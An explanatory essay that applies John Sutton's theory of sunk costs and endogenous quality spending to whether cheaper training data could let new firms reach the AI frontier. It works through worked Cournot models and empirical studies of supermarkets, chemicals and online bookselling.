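# Does cheaper training data erode the advantage of leading AI firms? Sutton's theory of sunk costs applied to frontier AI

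## The claim that cheaper data will let new AI firms compete

A small number of companies, called *frontier labs*, have AI models at or near the highest general-purpose capability available, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They train these models on huge collections of text, code, images and recorded human work. Many people believe that these collections are what keeps other firms out, and predict that if models need less data, or if data costs less, firms without large datasets will be able to compete with the leaders.

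The economist John Sutton, of the London School of Economics, developed a theory that gives reason to doubt that cheaper data will let new AI firms compete. He studied markets in which a firm can win customers by spending more on the quality of its product. He argued that a few firms dominate such a market however large it grows, and that a fall in basic costs does not by itself make room for more firms.

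### The case for the entrant

*Entrant* here means a firm trying to join the frontier with less data, compute or money than the leaders have. The strongest form of the argument for entrants starts with the leaders' data, which includes years of records of how people use their products, plus material they licensed or paid experts to write. An entrant may hire equally good researchers and rent the same chips, but it cannot train on data it does not have. If a new training method cuts the data requirement to a tenth, a firm with a tenth of the leader's data can build the model that the leader sells today. The leader can use the new method too, but extra data brings smaller and smaller improvements, and some tasks have a ceiling (a face-recognition system cannot do better than zero errors). The remaining gap should therefore shrink to something few customers would notice.

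*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) quotes the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee for the premise that data decides who wins. Lee wrote in 2018 that, among developers with enough chips and good engineers, the amount of data determines whose algorithm is more accurate, and he counted this as an advantage for China. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, has also called data the hardest part of AI, harder than the model itself, according to *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

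Human language learning gives some reason to think that models could learn from much less data. An essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site estimated that a hearing person takes in about 200 million tokens of language (a token is a word or a piece of one), and added that deaf people who sign and read take in far less and are still fully intelligent. By 姚's account, OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on roughly a trillion tokens, about 5,000 times as much as a hearing person takes in.

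Investors are funding attempts to close that gap. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that wants to build models that learn without massive datasets, raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to the Harvard Department of Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026). "The next leap won't come from a bigger cluster," wrote GV, one of its venture capital backers, in *Better Wings*, but GV has a financial interest in the company's success. The founders have been more cautious. In the interview behind TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), they spoke of helping businesses that have too little data of their own to customise a model. One founder, Aidan Smith, suspected that data-efficient models would not be cheaper to run and might even have to be larger, as the brain is. If Smith is right, firms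 that save money on data will spend some of it on chips.

Data can also get cheaper when somebody else collects it. 姚 described a growing trade in such data: Snorkel AI, which used to sell labelling tools to developers, now sells finished datasets, and its valuation tripled in a year to more than $3.5 billion. Butcher (2026) reported in *This startup pivoted from EdTech into AI, and just hit $100M ARR* that OOAK, a French start-up with only $3.7 million in seed funding, reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue by selling real-world training data to frontier labs. An entrant can buy from such suppliers data that it would otherwise need years to gather, but so can the leading firms, which are OOAK's customers. The price may not fall at all, since 姚 also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that good public text for training will nearly run out between 2026 and 2032.

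Tucker and colleagues examined the claim that cheaper data will let new firms compete and found it "only partially correct". Newcomers do gain capabilities that were out of their reach, but the leaders' models improve as well, and a large firm may earn more from the same improvement. For example, a system that raises user engagement by 5% is worth more to a firm with more users. The 100% ceiling on reliability also helps entrants less than one might expect. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability is a gain of less than a percentage point, but it raises the average number of tasks a system completes before its first error from 99 to 999.

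Tucker and colleagues wrote in early 2020, using recommendation algorithms, face recognition and self-driving cars as examples. They left open which effect would be stronger and asked for more research on how a model's performance creates value for its owner. Sutton's theory is about a closely related link, how a better product affects a firm's income and, through it, the number of firms that can survive.

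### Barber shops and supermarkets

A barber needs a lease, some chairs and a few months' rent to open a shop. Spending five times as much on the premises would not bring in five times the customers or let the barber charge five times the price. So when a town doubles in size, roughly twice as many shops can cover their costs, and each shop's share of the town's haircuts falls by about half.

Unlike a barber, a supermarket chain can invest in larger stores and a better system of warehouses and deliveries, which let it offer the wider selection that shoppers like. When a city doubles in size, each chain can recover that investment from twice as many shoppers, so the chains invest more, and a newcomer has to match them before it can win the same customers. In *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?*, Ellickson (2007) found that four to six firms took most of the sales in each of 51 American markets,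 whatever the market's size. The study also found that the share of each barber shop or beauty salon shrank as markets grew, a contrast that Schrimpf (2024) drew from it in *Entry in supermarkets and retail*.

A *sunk cost* is spending that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. A barber who closes a rented shop can sell the chairs but cannot recover the money spent on plumbing and paint. The *setup cost* is the sunk cost of entering at the lowest quality that sells. Every firm must pay it, and economists call it exogenous because it is set by technology rather than chosen by the firm. *Quality spending* is sunk spending that a firm chooses the amount of, to make buyers willing to pay more. Economists call it endogenous, and the usual examples are research and advertising. *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry* (Ellickson, 2000) gives an example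 closer to AI. A chipmaker that builds a more advanced factory can make faster chips and charge more for them, without a higher cost per chip.

*Market size* is the total amount buyers spend in a market, and *concentration* is the share of sales held by the largest firm or firms, such as the top four.

When setup is the only significant sunk cost, concentration can fall towards zero as the market grows, because more buyers can support more firms. But if spending on quality attracts buyers, firms spend more on it as the market grows, and the added revenue funds that spending instead of supporting more firms. Sutton calls this *escalation*, and it keeps concentration from falling towards zero, however large the market becomes.

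Sutton set out the argument in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), with studies of twenty food and drink markets in six countries, and extended it from advertising to research in a second book in 1998. *Technological concentrations*, a review in Times Higher Education, praised that book but pointed to problems where Sutton tried to fit neat theories to messy evidence. Symeonidis found support for the broad pattern, at least in British manufacturing, where concentration fell with market size in industries with exogenous sunk costs, but this relationship did not hold in industries that spent heavily on advertising or research.

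Sutton's theory sets a floor on market concentration, but it does not predict exactly how many firms a market will hold or which firms will survive. A newcomer with a much better training method could replace one of today's leaders without changing the number of leaders.

Whether cheaper data lets new firms compete depends largely on what the leaders do with the saving. If a tenfold cut in data needs lets an entrant build a model as good as today's best, but the leaders respond by training a better one that customers prefer, the entrant will still be behind.

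### What a frontier lab pays for

Building a frontier model takes data, researchers and *compute*, the processing power that a lab uses to run experiments, train models and serve them to customers. Most of this spending comes before the first sale. A lab cannot get back the salaries it paid or the chip-hours it used on a training run, so those costs are sunk. If the lab owns its chips, it can sell them or switch them to serving customers, so only their loss in value is sunk. The cost of serving customers rises and falls with sales, because the lab pays for a little more computing and electricity each time a customer uses the model.

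The Brookings Institution working paper *Market concentration implications of foundation models* argues that the market for the most advanced models tends strongly towards concentration. Training is expensive and each additional use is very cheap, so a firm's average cost falls as it serves more customers. The paper also cites scarce talent, data and computing power as obstacles for newcomers.

By Sutton's reasoning, high training costs alone do not show that the market will stay concentrated. The same paper describes a potential market that may include the whole economy. If training were simply a setup cost, fixed by technology and the same for every firm, a market that large could cover it many times over and support many frontier labs. Concentration lasts only if training costs grow with the market. How much cheaper data matters therefore depends on how much of a lab's budget is setup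 cost and how much is quality spending, which the total budget does not show.

### The market in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the most capable public models. The best *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. The difference in resources is larger than this lag suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. Yet *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported in September that Chinese labs have been narrowing the gap in capability with less compute and fewer tokens. American federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this by training on American models, but analysts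 thought this was not the whole explanation.

Those who believe cheaper data will let new firms compete can cite how little the followers spend, but supporters of Sutton's theory can reply that the firms in the lead spend more.

### Cheaper AI, more sellers and more frontier labs

People who say that AI is becoming more competitive may mean that prices are falling, that more firms sell AI, or that more firms have reached the frontier. Any of these can happen without the others.

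Prices can fall even if no new frontier lab enters the market. Three existing firms can drive prices down by undercutting one another, and one good open-weight model can do so by making it hard to charge much for any model weaker than the latest release.

The number of sellers can rise just as easily. A company that makes software for hospitals can sell an AI product by renting a leader's model or downloading an open one, without training a model from scratch. OOAK found a large business in AI by supplying the frontier labs rather than competing with them. Even in Ellickson's supermarket study, the total number of firms grew with the market, though the additional firms were a fringe of low-quality stores. Much of what Tucker and colleagues accept in the entrant's claim also concerns the number of sellers, since they expect applications to become easier to make.

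The entrant's claim and Sutton's theory differ on the number of frontier labs. Lower prices and many new AI companies are compatible with both, so they are poor evidence for either. The number of frontier labs also matters for policy. The Brookings paper argues that if only one or a few firms can make the leading models, governments may have to regulate them somewhat like public utilities.

Deciding which view fits frontier AI takes five checks, and they are best made in this order:

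1. Which cost falls when data gets cheaper? It may be the setup cost, or the cost of every level of quality including the highest, or (if Smith's suspicion about larger models is right) one part of the bill while another part rises.
2. How much capability does extra spending buy? If a lab that spends ten times as much gets a barely better model, escalation does not pay, and AI is closer to barbering than to supermarkets.
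3. How much more will buyers pay for a more capable model? Sutton's mechanism needs customers who pay extra for the better product or switch to it. Customers for whom last year's model is good enough do neither.
4. How much of a leader's work can rivals copy, and how soon? A lab that spends a billion dollars on an improvement gets little lasting protection from it if others can reproduce the result within months for a small fraction of the price.
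5. What do spending and market shares show? If Sutton's theory fits, the leaders' budgets should climb as the market grows while the number of frontier labs stays small. If the entrant's claim is right, that number should rise as data gets cheaper, and the new arrivals should be firms that started with little data of their own.

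## Working out how many firms a market can hold

In Sutton's theory, the number of firms a market can hold depends on four numbers. Two are the market size, S, and the setup cost, F0. The third, the *price of quality*, a, scales the cost of every quality level above the basic one. The fourth, the *cost exponent*, γ (gamma), measures how steeply cost rises with quality. Sutton and Avner Shaked published the core of the argument in 1987, and in his 1991 book Sutton turned it into a model simple enough to solve by hand. In a large market, γ almost entirely determines the number of firms, and halving F0 or a changes that number very little.

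### When setup is the only sunk cost

Suppose N firms sell identical products, each unit costs c to supply, and buyers spend S in total whatever the price. Each firm chooses how much to sell, knowing that extra sales push the price down (Cournot competition). If the firms together sell X units, the price is S/X, and a firm selling x units makes a profit of Sx/X − cx. Its profit is highest when S(X − x)/X² = c. Identical firms sell equal amounts, so X = Nx and the price is c × N/(N − 1). This is twice the unit cost with two firms and 11% above it with ten.

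A firm's revenue is S/N. After paying for the units it sells, it keeps 1/N of that revenue, or S/N². More firms enter as long as S/N² is larger than the setup cost, so entry stops at

N = √(S/F0)

In a market of size 1,000 with a setup cost of 10, ten firms can survive. Cut the setup cost to 5 and the market holds 14. This is the entrant's claim as a formula: cheaper entry brings in more firms, and a large enough market can hold any number of them. (Doubling the market adds only 41% more firms, fewer than in the barber shop example, because every extra firm also squeezes the others' margins. Barbers on different streets compete less directly.)

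The number of firms also depends on how hard they compete on price. *The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon, 2008) explains that if firms with identical products undercut one another down to cost, a second entrant can never recover its setup cost, so the market holds one firm. Differences between products soften price competition and allow the market to hold more firms.

### What a better product earns

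Now let firms spend on quality, w. A basic product has w = 1, and a product with w = 2 can sell at twice the basic price, because buyers choose whatever gives them the most quality per dollar. A firm that wants quality w pays a sunk cost of

F(w) = F0 + (a/γ)(w^γ − 1)

At w = 1 the second term is zero and the firm pays only the setup cost. Above w = 1 the cost rises with quality, and γ determines how fast. With γ = 4, w^γ is 16 at twice the basic quality and 81 at three times. A higher γ means returns to quality spending diminish faster.

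Román (2010), in *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*, divides the game into three stages. Firms decide whether to enter, then choose and pay for their quality, and finally compete for sales with that quality fixed. Economists solve such a game backwards because a firm choosing its quality has to anticipate what that quality will earn.

So start with the competition for sales. Take one firm with quality w, facing N − 1 rivals that all have quality v. Its profit before sunk costs is

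S × [1 − 1/(w/v + 1/(N − 1))]²

Quality enters the formula only as the ratio w/v, so if every firm doubles its quality, no firm earns more. When w equals v, each firm's profit is S/N², the same as in the model without quality.

In the earlier market of 1,000, ten firms each earn 10 and pay 10 for setup. With a = 20 and γ = 4, a firm that makes its product 20% better spends an extra 5.4, and its profit before sunk costs rises from 10 to 56. The profit of each of the other nine falls from 10 to 7.2, which no longer covers its setup cost. The ten-firm market cannot last, because any firm can gain a great deal by spending a little more than the others.

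The same formula implies that a firm whose quality is too far below the leaders' will sell nothing. Suppose three leaders have equal quality and charge 1.5 times their cost per unit. A newcomer whose product is half as good would have to charge half their price, which is less than its own cost per unit, so it would sell nothing rather than half as much as a leader. It would need more than two-thirds of the leaders' quality to make any sales.

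### How far firms raise quality

When N firms have equal quality, a firm that improves its product by 1% raises its profit before sunk costs by about 2(N − 1)²/N percent, which is 16% with ten firms and 2.7% with three. The percentage gain is larger in a crowded market because each firm starts with a small share and has many rivals to take customers from.

Each firm stops improving when the next small improvement costs as much as it earns. This is the first-order condition:

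2S(N − 1)²/N³ = a × w^γ

The right-hand side is the cost of a small proportional improvement. From the cost formula, it equals γ × [F − (F0 − a/γ)], where F is the firm's total sunk cost, including setup.

Entry works as before, except that firms now have to cover F and not just F0. They keep arriving until nobody earns anything beyond sunk costs, which is the zero-profit condition:

S/N² = F

Divide the first-order condition by the zero-profit condition, rearrange, and the result is

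(N − 1)²/N = (γ/2) × [1 − (F0 − a/γ)/F]

As the market grows, firms spend more, so F grows as well. F0 and a stay where they were, the fraction (F0 − a/γ)/F shrinks towards zero, and the formula becomes

(N − 1)²/N = γ/2

S, F0 and a have all dropped out, so the number of firms in a very large market depends only on γ. Sheldon's account of the cost curve explains why. At high quality, making a product 1% better raises a firm's sunk cost by about γ percent, because the setup cost F0 is a trivial part of the total and changing a scales the total without affecting the percentage. Firms compare this percentage cost with a percentage gain that depends on N, and the two match at one value of N.

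Ellickson solved the limit directly, as N = 1 + γ/4 + √(γ/2 + γ²/16). Some values:

| Cost exponent γ | Cost of doubling quality, at high quality | Firms in a very large market | Share of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as much | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times | 2.6 | 38% |
| 4 | 16 times | 3.7 | 27% |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 6.9 | 15% |
| 20 | about 1,000,000 times | 11.9 | 8% |

In the last row, a firm must spend a million times as much to double its quality, yet a very large market still holds only about twelve firms. Diminishing returns have to be extremely steep before this model predicts a market with many small firms, like barber shops.

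The formula treats N as continuous, but a real market would hold a whole number of firms, so N should be rounded down. The value for γ = 1 is an edge case. Sheldon requires γ to be above 1, and Román assumes it is high enough that the first-order condition gives a firm's best choice of quality overall, not just the best among similar levels.

### What happens on the way to the limit

Firms in a small market spend nothing on quality because there are too few customers for them to recover the cost. With F0 = 10, a = 20 and γ = 4, firms start spending when the market reaches a size of about 69, at which point it holds 2.6 firms. As the market grows further, the number of firms rises slowly towards 3.7.

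The number of firms rises slowly because F0 is larger than a/γ in this example. If the two were equal, the number would stop changing once quality spending began, and if F0 were smaller, it would overshoot and then fall. Ford and Stern (2011) give an example of overshooting in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, where firms start to spend on quality at a market size of about 1,000. Their parameters imply that the number of firms then falls from about 3.2 towards 2.6 and that the price rises by roughly a tenth. Buyers still gain because quality grows much faster than price. Low setup costs let more firms into such a market temporarily but do not prevent concentration.

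Ellickson pointed out that near the equilibrium of Sutton's 1991 model, a firm lowers its quality when its rivals raise theirs. Spending escalates in this model because a larger market makes a better product worth more to every firm, not because each firm responds to its rivals' spending by spending more, as is commonly thought. Firms do respond that way in a variant Ellickson built, in which better products attract money that buyers used to spend on other things.

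### Halving each cost in turn

Take the market of 1,000 with F0 = 10, a = 20 and γ = 4, and halve one cost at a time.

| | Firms without quality spending | Firms with quality spending | Sunk cost per firm | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 3.59 | 77.5 | 1.95 |
| F0 halved to 5 | 14 | 3.73 | 71.8 | 1.95 |
| a halved to 10 | 10 | 3.53 | 80.3 | 2.32 |

Halving the setup cost makes room for four more firms when firms don't spend on quality, but only about a seventh of a firm when they do. With quality spending, each firm saves 5 on setup but still sinks more than 70 in total, most of which it chooses to spend to keep up with the others.

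Halving the price of quality slightly reduces the number of firms. Each firm's total sunk cost rises from 77.5 to 80.3, even though every improvement has become cheaper. Firms decide how much to spend based on what a better product will earn, which has hardly changed, so they use the saving to buy about a fifth more quality.

The market holds three whole firms in every row. Those three earn a profit, but a fourth firm would lose money, both at the starting values and after either cost is halved.

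Market growth helps entrants no more than cheaper inputs do. When the market grows a hundredfold, to 100,000, the number of firms rises only from 3.59 to 3.73, while each firm's sunk cost rises from 77.5 to almost 7,200 and quality triples. If firms could not spend on quality, the same growth would raise the number of firms from ten to a hundred.

Cheaper inputs can change the number of firms in a large market if they change γ. If a new technique makes the highest quality levels cheaper relative to the middle ones, and γ falls from 4 to 3, the limit drops from 3.7 firms to 3.2, so even this kind of saving works against the entrant. For more firms to survive, the last increments of quality must become more expensive relative to the earlier ones. The model cannot show whether cheaper data lowers F0, a or γ, because that depends on how labs use data.

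### Sunk spending as a share of revenue

The zero-profit condition also gives a ratio of sunk spending to revenue that can be compared with company accounts. Each firm has revenue of S/N and sunk spending of S/N², so sunk spending is 1/N of revenue, or 28% at the example's starting values. If entry stops at a whole number of firms and leaves them some profit, the ratio is lower, at 24% with three firms.

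How this ratio changes as a market grows is more informative than its level. When setup is the only sunk cost, the ratio falls towards zero, because a fixed cost shrinks relative to the industry's growing sales. When firms compete on quality, the ratio settles at a constant, which is 27% when γ = 4. An industry whose research budgets grow in step with its sales over a long period looks like the second case.

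The rule only applies to a market that has settled down. Sheldon reports that American biotechnology companies spent 71.4% of their sales on research between 1996 and 2000, compared with 10.5% for drugs and medicines. Under the rule, a market with the biotechnology figure would have room for 1.4 firms, yet six firms were running most of the American trials of genetically modified crops from 1998. Presumably the companies were spending on products they had yet to sell, which a young industry can do for as long as investors pay for it.

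### A floor that does not depend on the details

The figure of 3.7 firms in the example assumes a particular kind of price competition among identical firms, and different assumptions would give a different number. In *Sunk Cost and Market Structure*, a review of Sutton's 1991 book, Stewart agreed with Sutton that this sensitivity to detail is a main weakness of game-theoretic models of industry.

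In his 1998 book, Sutton instead considered a whole class of plausible models and asked "whether anything can be said about the set of outcomes" that any of them could support (quoted in Amendola, Gaffard and Musso, 2002, *Viability of Innovation Processes, Emergence and Stability of Market Structures*). *Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) reviews the research that grew out of this, which economists call the bounds approach.

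Sutton's theory requires a market to meet only two conditions. The viability condition is that every firm covers its sunk costs. The stability condition is that no gap remains that a new firm could fill at a profit. Both are weak requirements, because they assume only that firms do not lose money forever and that somebody eventually notices an opportunity, regardless of how firms set prices or who moved first.

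The floor on concentration depends on a number that Sutton called alpha. Suppose a new entrant spends k times as much on quality as the highest-spending firm in the market. However many firms are already there, its better product will earn a profit, before sunk costs, of at least some fraction g of the market's existing sales. Alpha is the largest value of g divided by k that any choice of k gives. Vahaly, reviewing the 1998 book, described alpha as the profitability of a new entrant relative to what existing firms currently spend on research.

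Suppose an outsider who spends three times as much as the leader is sure to earn 30% of existing sales, so alpha is 10%. The leader in such a market could not have a share of only 5%. By viability, it cannot have spent more than it takes in, so its spending would be at most 5% of the market's sales. An outsider could spend three times as much, which is at most 15%, and earn 30%. Some firm would take that opportunity, so the market would not be stable.

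For the general proof, call the market's sales Y, the top-quality firm's share of them C, and its spending on quality F. Viability requires F to be no more than C × Y. Stability requires that the outsider cannot gain, so g × Y is no more than k × F. Together, these conditions give C ≥ F/Y ≥ g/k, and g/k is alpha. Market size cancels out, so as long as alpha does not shrink, the top firm's share cannot fall below it however large the market becomes. This is Sutton's non-convergence theorem. The stability condition also means that the top firm spends at least alpha times the market's sales on quality, so its spending has to grow with the market.

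Because the theorem is so general, it sets only a low minimum, alpha, on the leader's market share. With γ = 4, an outsider does best by offering a product 1.5 times as good as the best one on sale. Its rivals cannot sell below cost for long, so it is sure to earn at least a ninth of the market's spending. In a large market, developing this product costs about five times what the leader spent, which makes alpha 2.2%. The full model, with the same γ, gives each firm 27%. Much of the gap arises because the proof assumes that the outsider's rivals sell at cost and allows the leader to spend its entire revenue on quality. The theorem therefore rules out complete fragmentation, but predicting a market with three or four firms requires the full model and its assumptions.

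Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, similarly argues that in competition policy it still makes sense to ask whether a particular merger helps or harms innovation, because the minimum concentration could be quite low and markets can be more concentrated than the minimum. Finding one firm with 60% of a market is therefore consistent with Sutton's theory but gives it little support.

### What the floor depends on

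Six assumptions matter. When one of them fails, the floor may drop or disappear, or it may hardly move.

The first is that spending on entry and quality is sunk. If a firm could get all its money back on leaving, it could enter whenever prices rose and leave when they fell, and that threat would hold prices down no matter how few firms there were. According to Sheldon, Sutton regarded this as a "knife-edge" result because it requires sunk costs of exactly zero. Partial recovery has much less effect. If firms can resell half of what they buy, F0 and a both halve, but the limit stays the same because it doesn't depend on either.

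The model also gives every firm the same cost curve. If one firm can buy quality more cheaply than its rivals, it will choose more of it and take a larger share, so actual concentration will usually be higher than if costs were equal. But the guaranteed minimum concentration will be lower. If outsiders must pay twice what the leader pays for the same quality, they are less of a threat, and the proof guarantees only half of alpha.

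For the number of firms to stay limited, buyers have to agree on what counts as better, though they can differ in how much they will pay for it. Ellickson describes versions of the model with rich and poor buyers in which firms choose different quality levels to serve different income bands, and the number of firms is still limited. Disagreement about what counts as better weakens the limit more, because a drug company that outspends everybody on heart disease wins no customers from a maker of cancer drugs. This is why Sutton's scheme classes pharmaceuticals as a low-alpha industry despite their enormous research budgets, a classification that the Times Higher Education review found awkward. Anderson and Sheldon (2018), in *R&D Concentration in Soybean and Cotton Markets*, write the floor on the top firm's market share as alpha multiplied by h, a measure of how similar the products in a market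 are. Sheldon suggests using the largest product class's share of sales for h. With an alpha of 10% and a largest class that makes up 30% of sales, the floor is only 3%.

A market is limited to a few firms only if higher quality raises sunk cost far more than it raises the cost of each use. If a product twice as good also costs twice as much to supply, the firm can charge double but gains nothing from the improvement. Alpha is then zero, and the market can fragment like any other. The faster the cost of each use rises with quality, the more firms the market can hold. If that cost rises with the square root of quality, a γ of 4 has the same effect as a γ of 8, and the limit goes from 3.7 firms to 5.8. This matters for AI if more capable models are also more expensive to run. Ellickson showed that in Sutton's model halving the cost of each use is worth as much to a firm as doubling quality,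 so a race to spend on cutting running costs can also produce a market with a few large firms.

Copying reduces a firm's incentive to spend on quality. If half of every proportional gain in quality leaks to all rivals before sales begin, a firm gets half the benefit of its own spending, and the effect on the limit is again the same as doubling γ. If everything leaks at once, no firm gains by improving first, so firms stop spending on quality and their number depends on the setup cost, as it does for barbers. Gilbert notes that patents give little protection against copying in many industries, but that secrecy can protect a firm instead, as can the large investments an imitator would need to make in addition to copying the idea.

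Firms may also license their technology to rivals for a fee. *Endogenous R&D Investment and Market Structure* (Anderson and Sheldon, 2011) added licensing to Sutton's theory and found that concentration can fall lower than in his version, though it still does not approach zero in large markets. In the paper's two-firm example, the established firm offered a licence only if improving quality was relatively cheap and the two products were not close substitutes. If the products are close substitutes, a leader has little reason to license its best work, because the other firm would use it to win the leader's customers.

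The last assumption is that the game is played once. Real firms pay for quality again with every product generation, so S should be the sales made during one generation. Shorter generations reduce S, but in a large market this hardly changes the number of firms. A bigger difficulty is that viability only requires firms to cover their costs eventually, and until then a market can hold more firms than it can support. Sheldon says this leads to mergers, exits, or a sudden jump in research spending. Amendola and colleagues go further and reject solving the game backwards. In their view, firms cannot know in advance whether an innovation will be profitable, and the market structure that emerges depends on how long new capacity takes to build and on who can finance the wait.

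That objection is strongest about which firms survive, which Sutton's model can't be used to predict because all its firms are identical. Ellickson found that the minimum level of concentration among American supermarkets stayed about the same for at least 25 years, while which chains were dominant changed substantially.

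## How well the theory has predicted other industries

Economists test Sutton's floor on concentration by plotting concentration against market size for many separate markets, such as cities. Markets of similar size can differ in concentration because price competition is fiercer in some places and some firms had a head start, so the theory predicts only the lower edge of the plotted points. That edge should fall towards zero as markets get larger if setup is the only sunk cost, but it should level off if firms compete through spending on quality.

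### Estimating the lower edge

Ellickson applied Sutton's procedure to American food shops. Let C be the four largest firms' share of sales. A share has to lie between 0 and 1, which makes it awkward to fit a curve to, so the procedure first converts it to ln(C/(1 − C)), which can take any value. The curve is

ln(C/(1 − C)) = b₀ + b₁/ln(S)

A computer picks b₀ and b₁ so that no point lies below the curve and the points sit as close above it as possible. As S grows, the last term shrinks toward zero and C approaches the floor, e^b₀/(1 + e^b₀). The floor is 34% when b₀ = −0.66 and 8.5% when b₀ = −2.38. It can never be exactly zero in this equation, so the question is whether it is too low to matter. The margin of error comes from fitting a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying record highs and lows, to the gaps between the points and the curve.

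The curve depends on the few least concentrated markets, so one wrong figure or one unusual city can lower it. In the 1998 data, New York City was much less concentrated than the other cities. Ellickson suspected that the city's limits on store size were the reason, but he kept New York in the estimates he reported.

Comparing different industries is also difficult because the same population is a larger market, relative to setup cost, for a product whose factories are cheaper to build. Sutton therefore had to divide each market's size by an engineering estimate of its setup cost. Ellickson could skip that step because he compared supermarkets in different American cities, where setup costs are roughly the same.

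### Manufacturers, newspapers and restaurants

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, Sutton divided his twenty food and drink markets by how much firms spent on advertising relative to sales. As markets grew, the lower bound on concentration fell towards zero where firms advertised little but levelled off where they advertised heavily. Bart Bronnenberg, Sanjay Dhar and Jean-Pierre Dubé later studied 31 packaged-goods industries in the 50 largest American metropolitan areas, and Román counts their results as support for Sutton.

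Chemical firms are a closer comparison to AI firms than heavy advertisers are, because they compete through research. In *Innovation and Market Structure*, Marín Uribe and Siotis (2002) divided the chemical industry as finely as their data allowed and used industry sources to establish which products buyers treat as substitutes. This matters because the theory predicts a lower minimum level of concentration when products serve different needs, as heart and cancer drugs do. Marín Uribe and Siotis found strong support for both of Sutton's books.

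Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel compared newspapers and restaurants, which both compete on quality, across American cities. A newspaper improves by hiring more reporters, whose salaries are the same whether it sells ten thousand copies or a million. Bigger cities had better newspapers but still only a few of them, so the market stayed concentrated. A restaurant improves mostly by spending more on each meal, so serving more customers doesn't lower the cost of quality per meal. Bigger cities had more restaurants, with a wider range of quality.

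### Supermarkets and their low-quality fringe

The clearest evidence comes from food shops, because large and small ones sell similar goods in the same cities. Ellickson's thesis separated supermarkets from small grocers by annual sales per store, using a cutoff of $1 million in 1972 and $2 million in 1998. Small grocers compete mostly by being nearby, while supermarkets compete mostly on the range of products they sell.

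| | Metropolitan areas | Average share of top four | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grocers, 1972 | 263 | 26% | 7.9–8.5% |
| Supermarkets, 1972 | 263 | 70% | 29.7–34.0% |
| Supermarkets, 1998 | 317 | 79% | 35.2–37.5% |

The ranges come from two versions of the curve. The gap between supermarkets and grocers is far larger than the margins of error. The supermarket floor depends little on extrapolating to infinitely large cities, because the curve is already within two percentage points of it at the size of the largest city in the 1972 data. The chains also escalated as the theory predicts, with the number of products in a typical store rising from 6,900 in 1964 to 30,000 in 1990.

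Larger markets did have more supermarket firms, however. In the later study, for which he drew the boundaries of the 51 markets from the areas that the chains' warehouses served, Ellickson found that only the low-quality fringe grew. The four to six leaders had not carved up the big cities between them. According to the thesis, they competed for the same shoppers, and a supermarket with large rivals nearby tended to be larger itself. (Two neighbouring stores might both be large because the neighbourhood suits large stores. To allow for this, Ellickson predicted the size of a rival's local stores from the size of its stores elsewhere.)

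In the hand-solved model, firms this far behind the leaders would sell nothing. Real fringe firms survive because some shoppers care about something other than range, such as the shop being close by. Those shoppers can keep a shop open for decades, but they don't help it become a leader, because the leaders' customers want a range it doesn't offer.

When an industry has a fringe, the total number of firms is a poor test of Sutton's theory, because the total can fall without the floor on concentration moving much. Between 1972 and 1998, the average number of supermarket firms in a metropolitan area fell from about 25 to 9, while the estimated floor rose by only a few points. Counting AI developers poses the same problem, since some of them, perhaps including the developers of open-weight models, may be a fringe.

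As a control, Ellickson also estimated the lower bound on concentration for barber shops and beauty salons, and found that it fell steadily to zero as markets grew. These businesses serve the same population as supermarkets, so the peculiarities of big American cities cannot easily explain why only supermarkets stayed concentrated.

### The same test in Chile

Román repeated the exercise with Chilean tax records from 1994 to 2000, covering 13 kinds of shop in 198 municipalities, all outside the big cities and with fewer than 50,000 people. Román measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal firms. In markets twice as large, the index was 29% lower for home supply stores but less than 3% lower for supermarkets, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The index was clearly lower in larger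 markets for all twelve kinds of shop other than supermarkets.

The supermarket floor, which looks like a confirmation of the theory, appeared only after Román deleted the 1% of observations with the smallest markets and the 1% with the lowest concentration. On the full data, it went to zero like the others. The least concentrated observations determine the floor, so deleting them partly assumes the answer. However, the same trimming hardly changed the results in the other trades he tried. Even so, a floor of about 0.08 is low enough to allow thirteen supermarkets of equal size.

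It is also unclear what the Chilean supermarkets were spending on. They were mostly single small shops that probably advertised little and had no use for a distribution centre. Román suggests that they invested in land to make room for a wider range of products. The pattern across trades fits Sutton's theory, but the study does not show that his mechanism produced it.

### Online bookselling

Unlike the industries in these tests, bookselling went through a sudden fall in basic costs in the late 1990s, which is what an entrant in AI is hoping for. An online bookshop could reach a whole country without renting premises in every town, and many people expected online retailers to undercut one another until nobody made much money.

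*Pricing, Sunk Costs, and Market Structure Online* (Latcovich and Smith, 2001) reports that as the online book market grew between 1997 and 2001, spending on advertising and websites escalated and no major new firm entered. Buyers responded more to that spending than to low prices. They could not visit the shop, so a well-known name gave them some assurance that the book would arrive. Market concentration and advertising as a share of sales were both much higher than in traditional bookselling.

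So cheaper premises did not produce more leading firms. But the internet also removed the protection that distance gave local shops. A high-street bookshop could keep customers who would not travel to a better shop in the next town, whereas online every seller was equally easy to reach. Some of the concentration may therefore have come from the loss of local protection, and would have appeared even without escalation. AI models have no local protection either, because a customer can reach any of them from anywhere.

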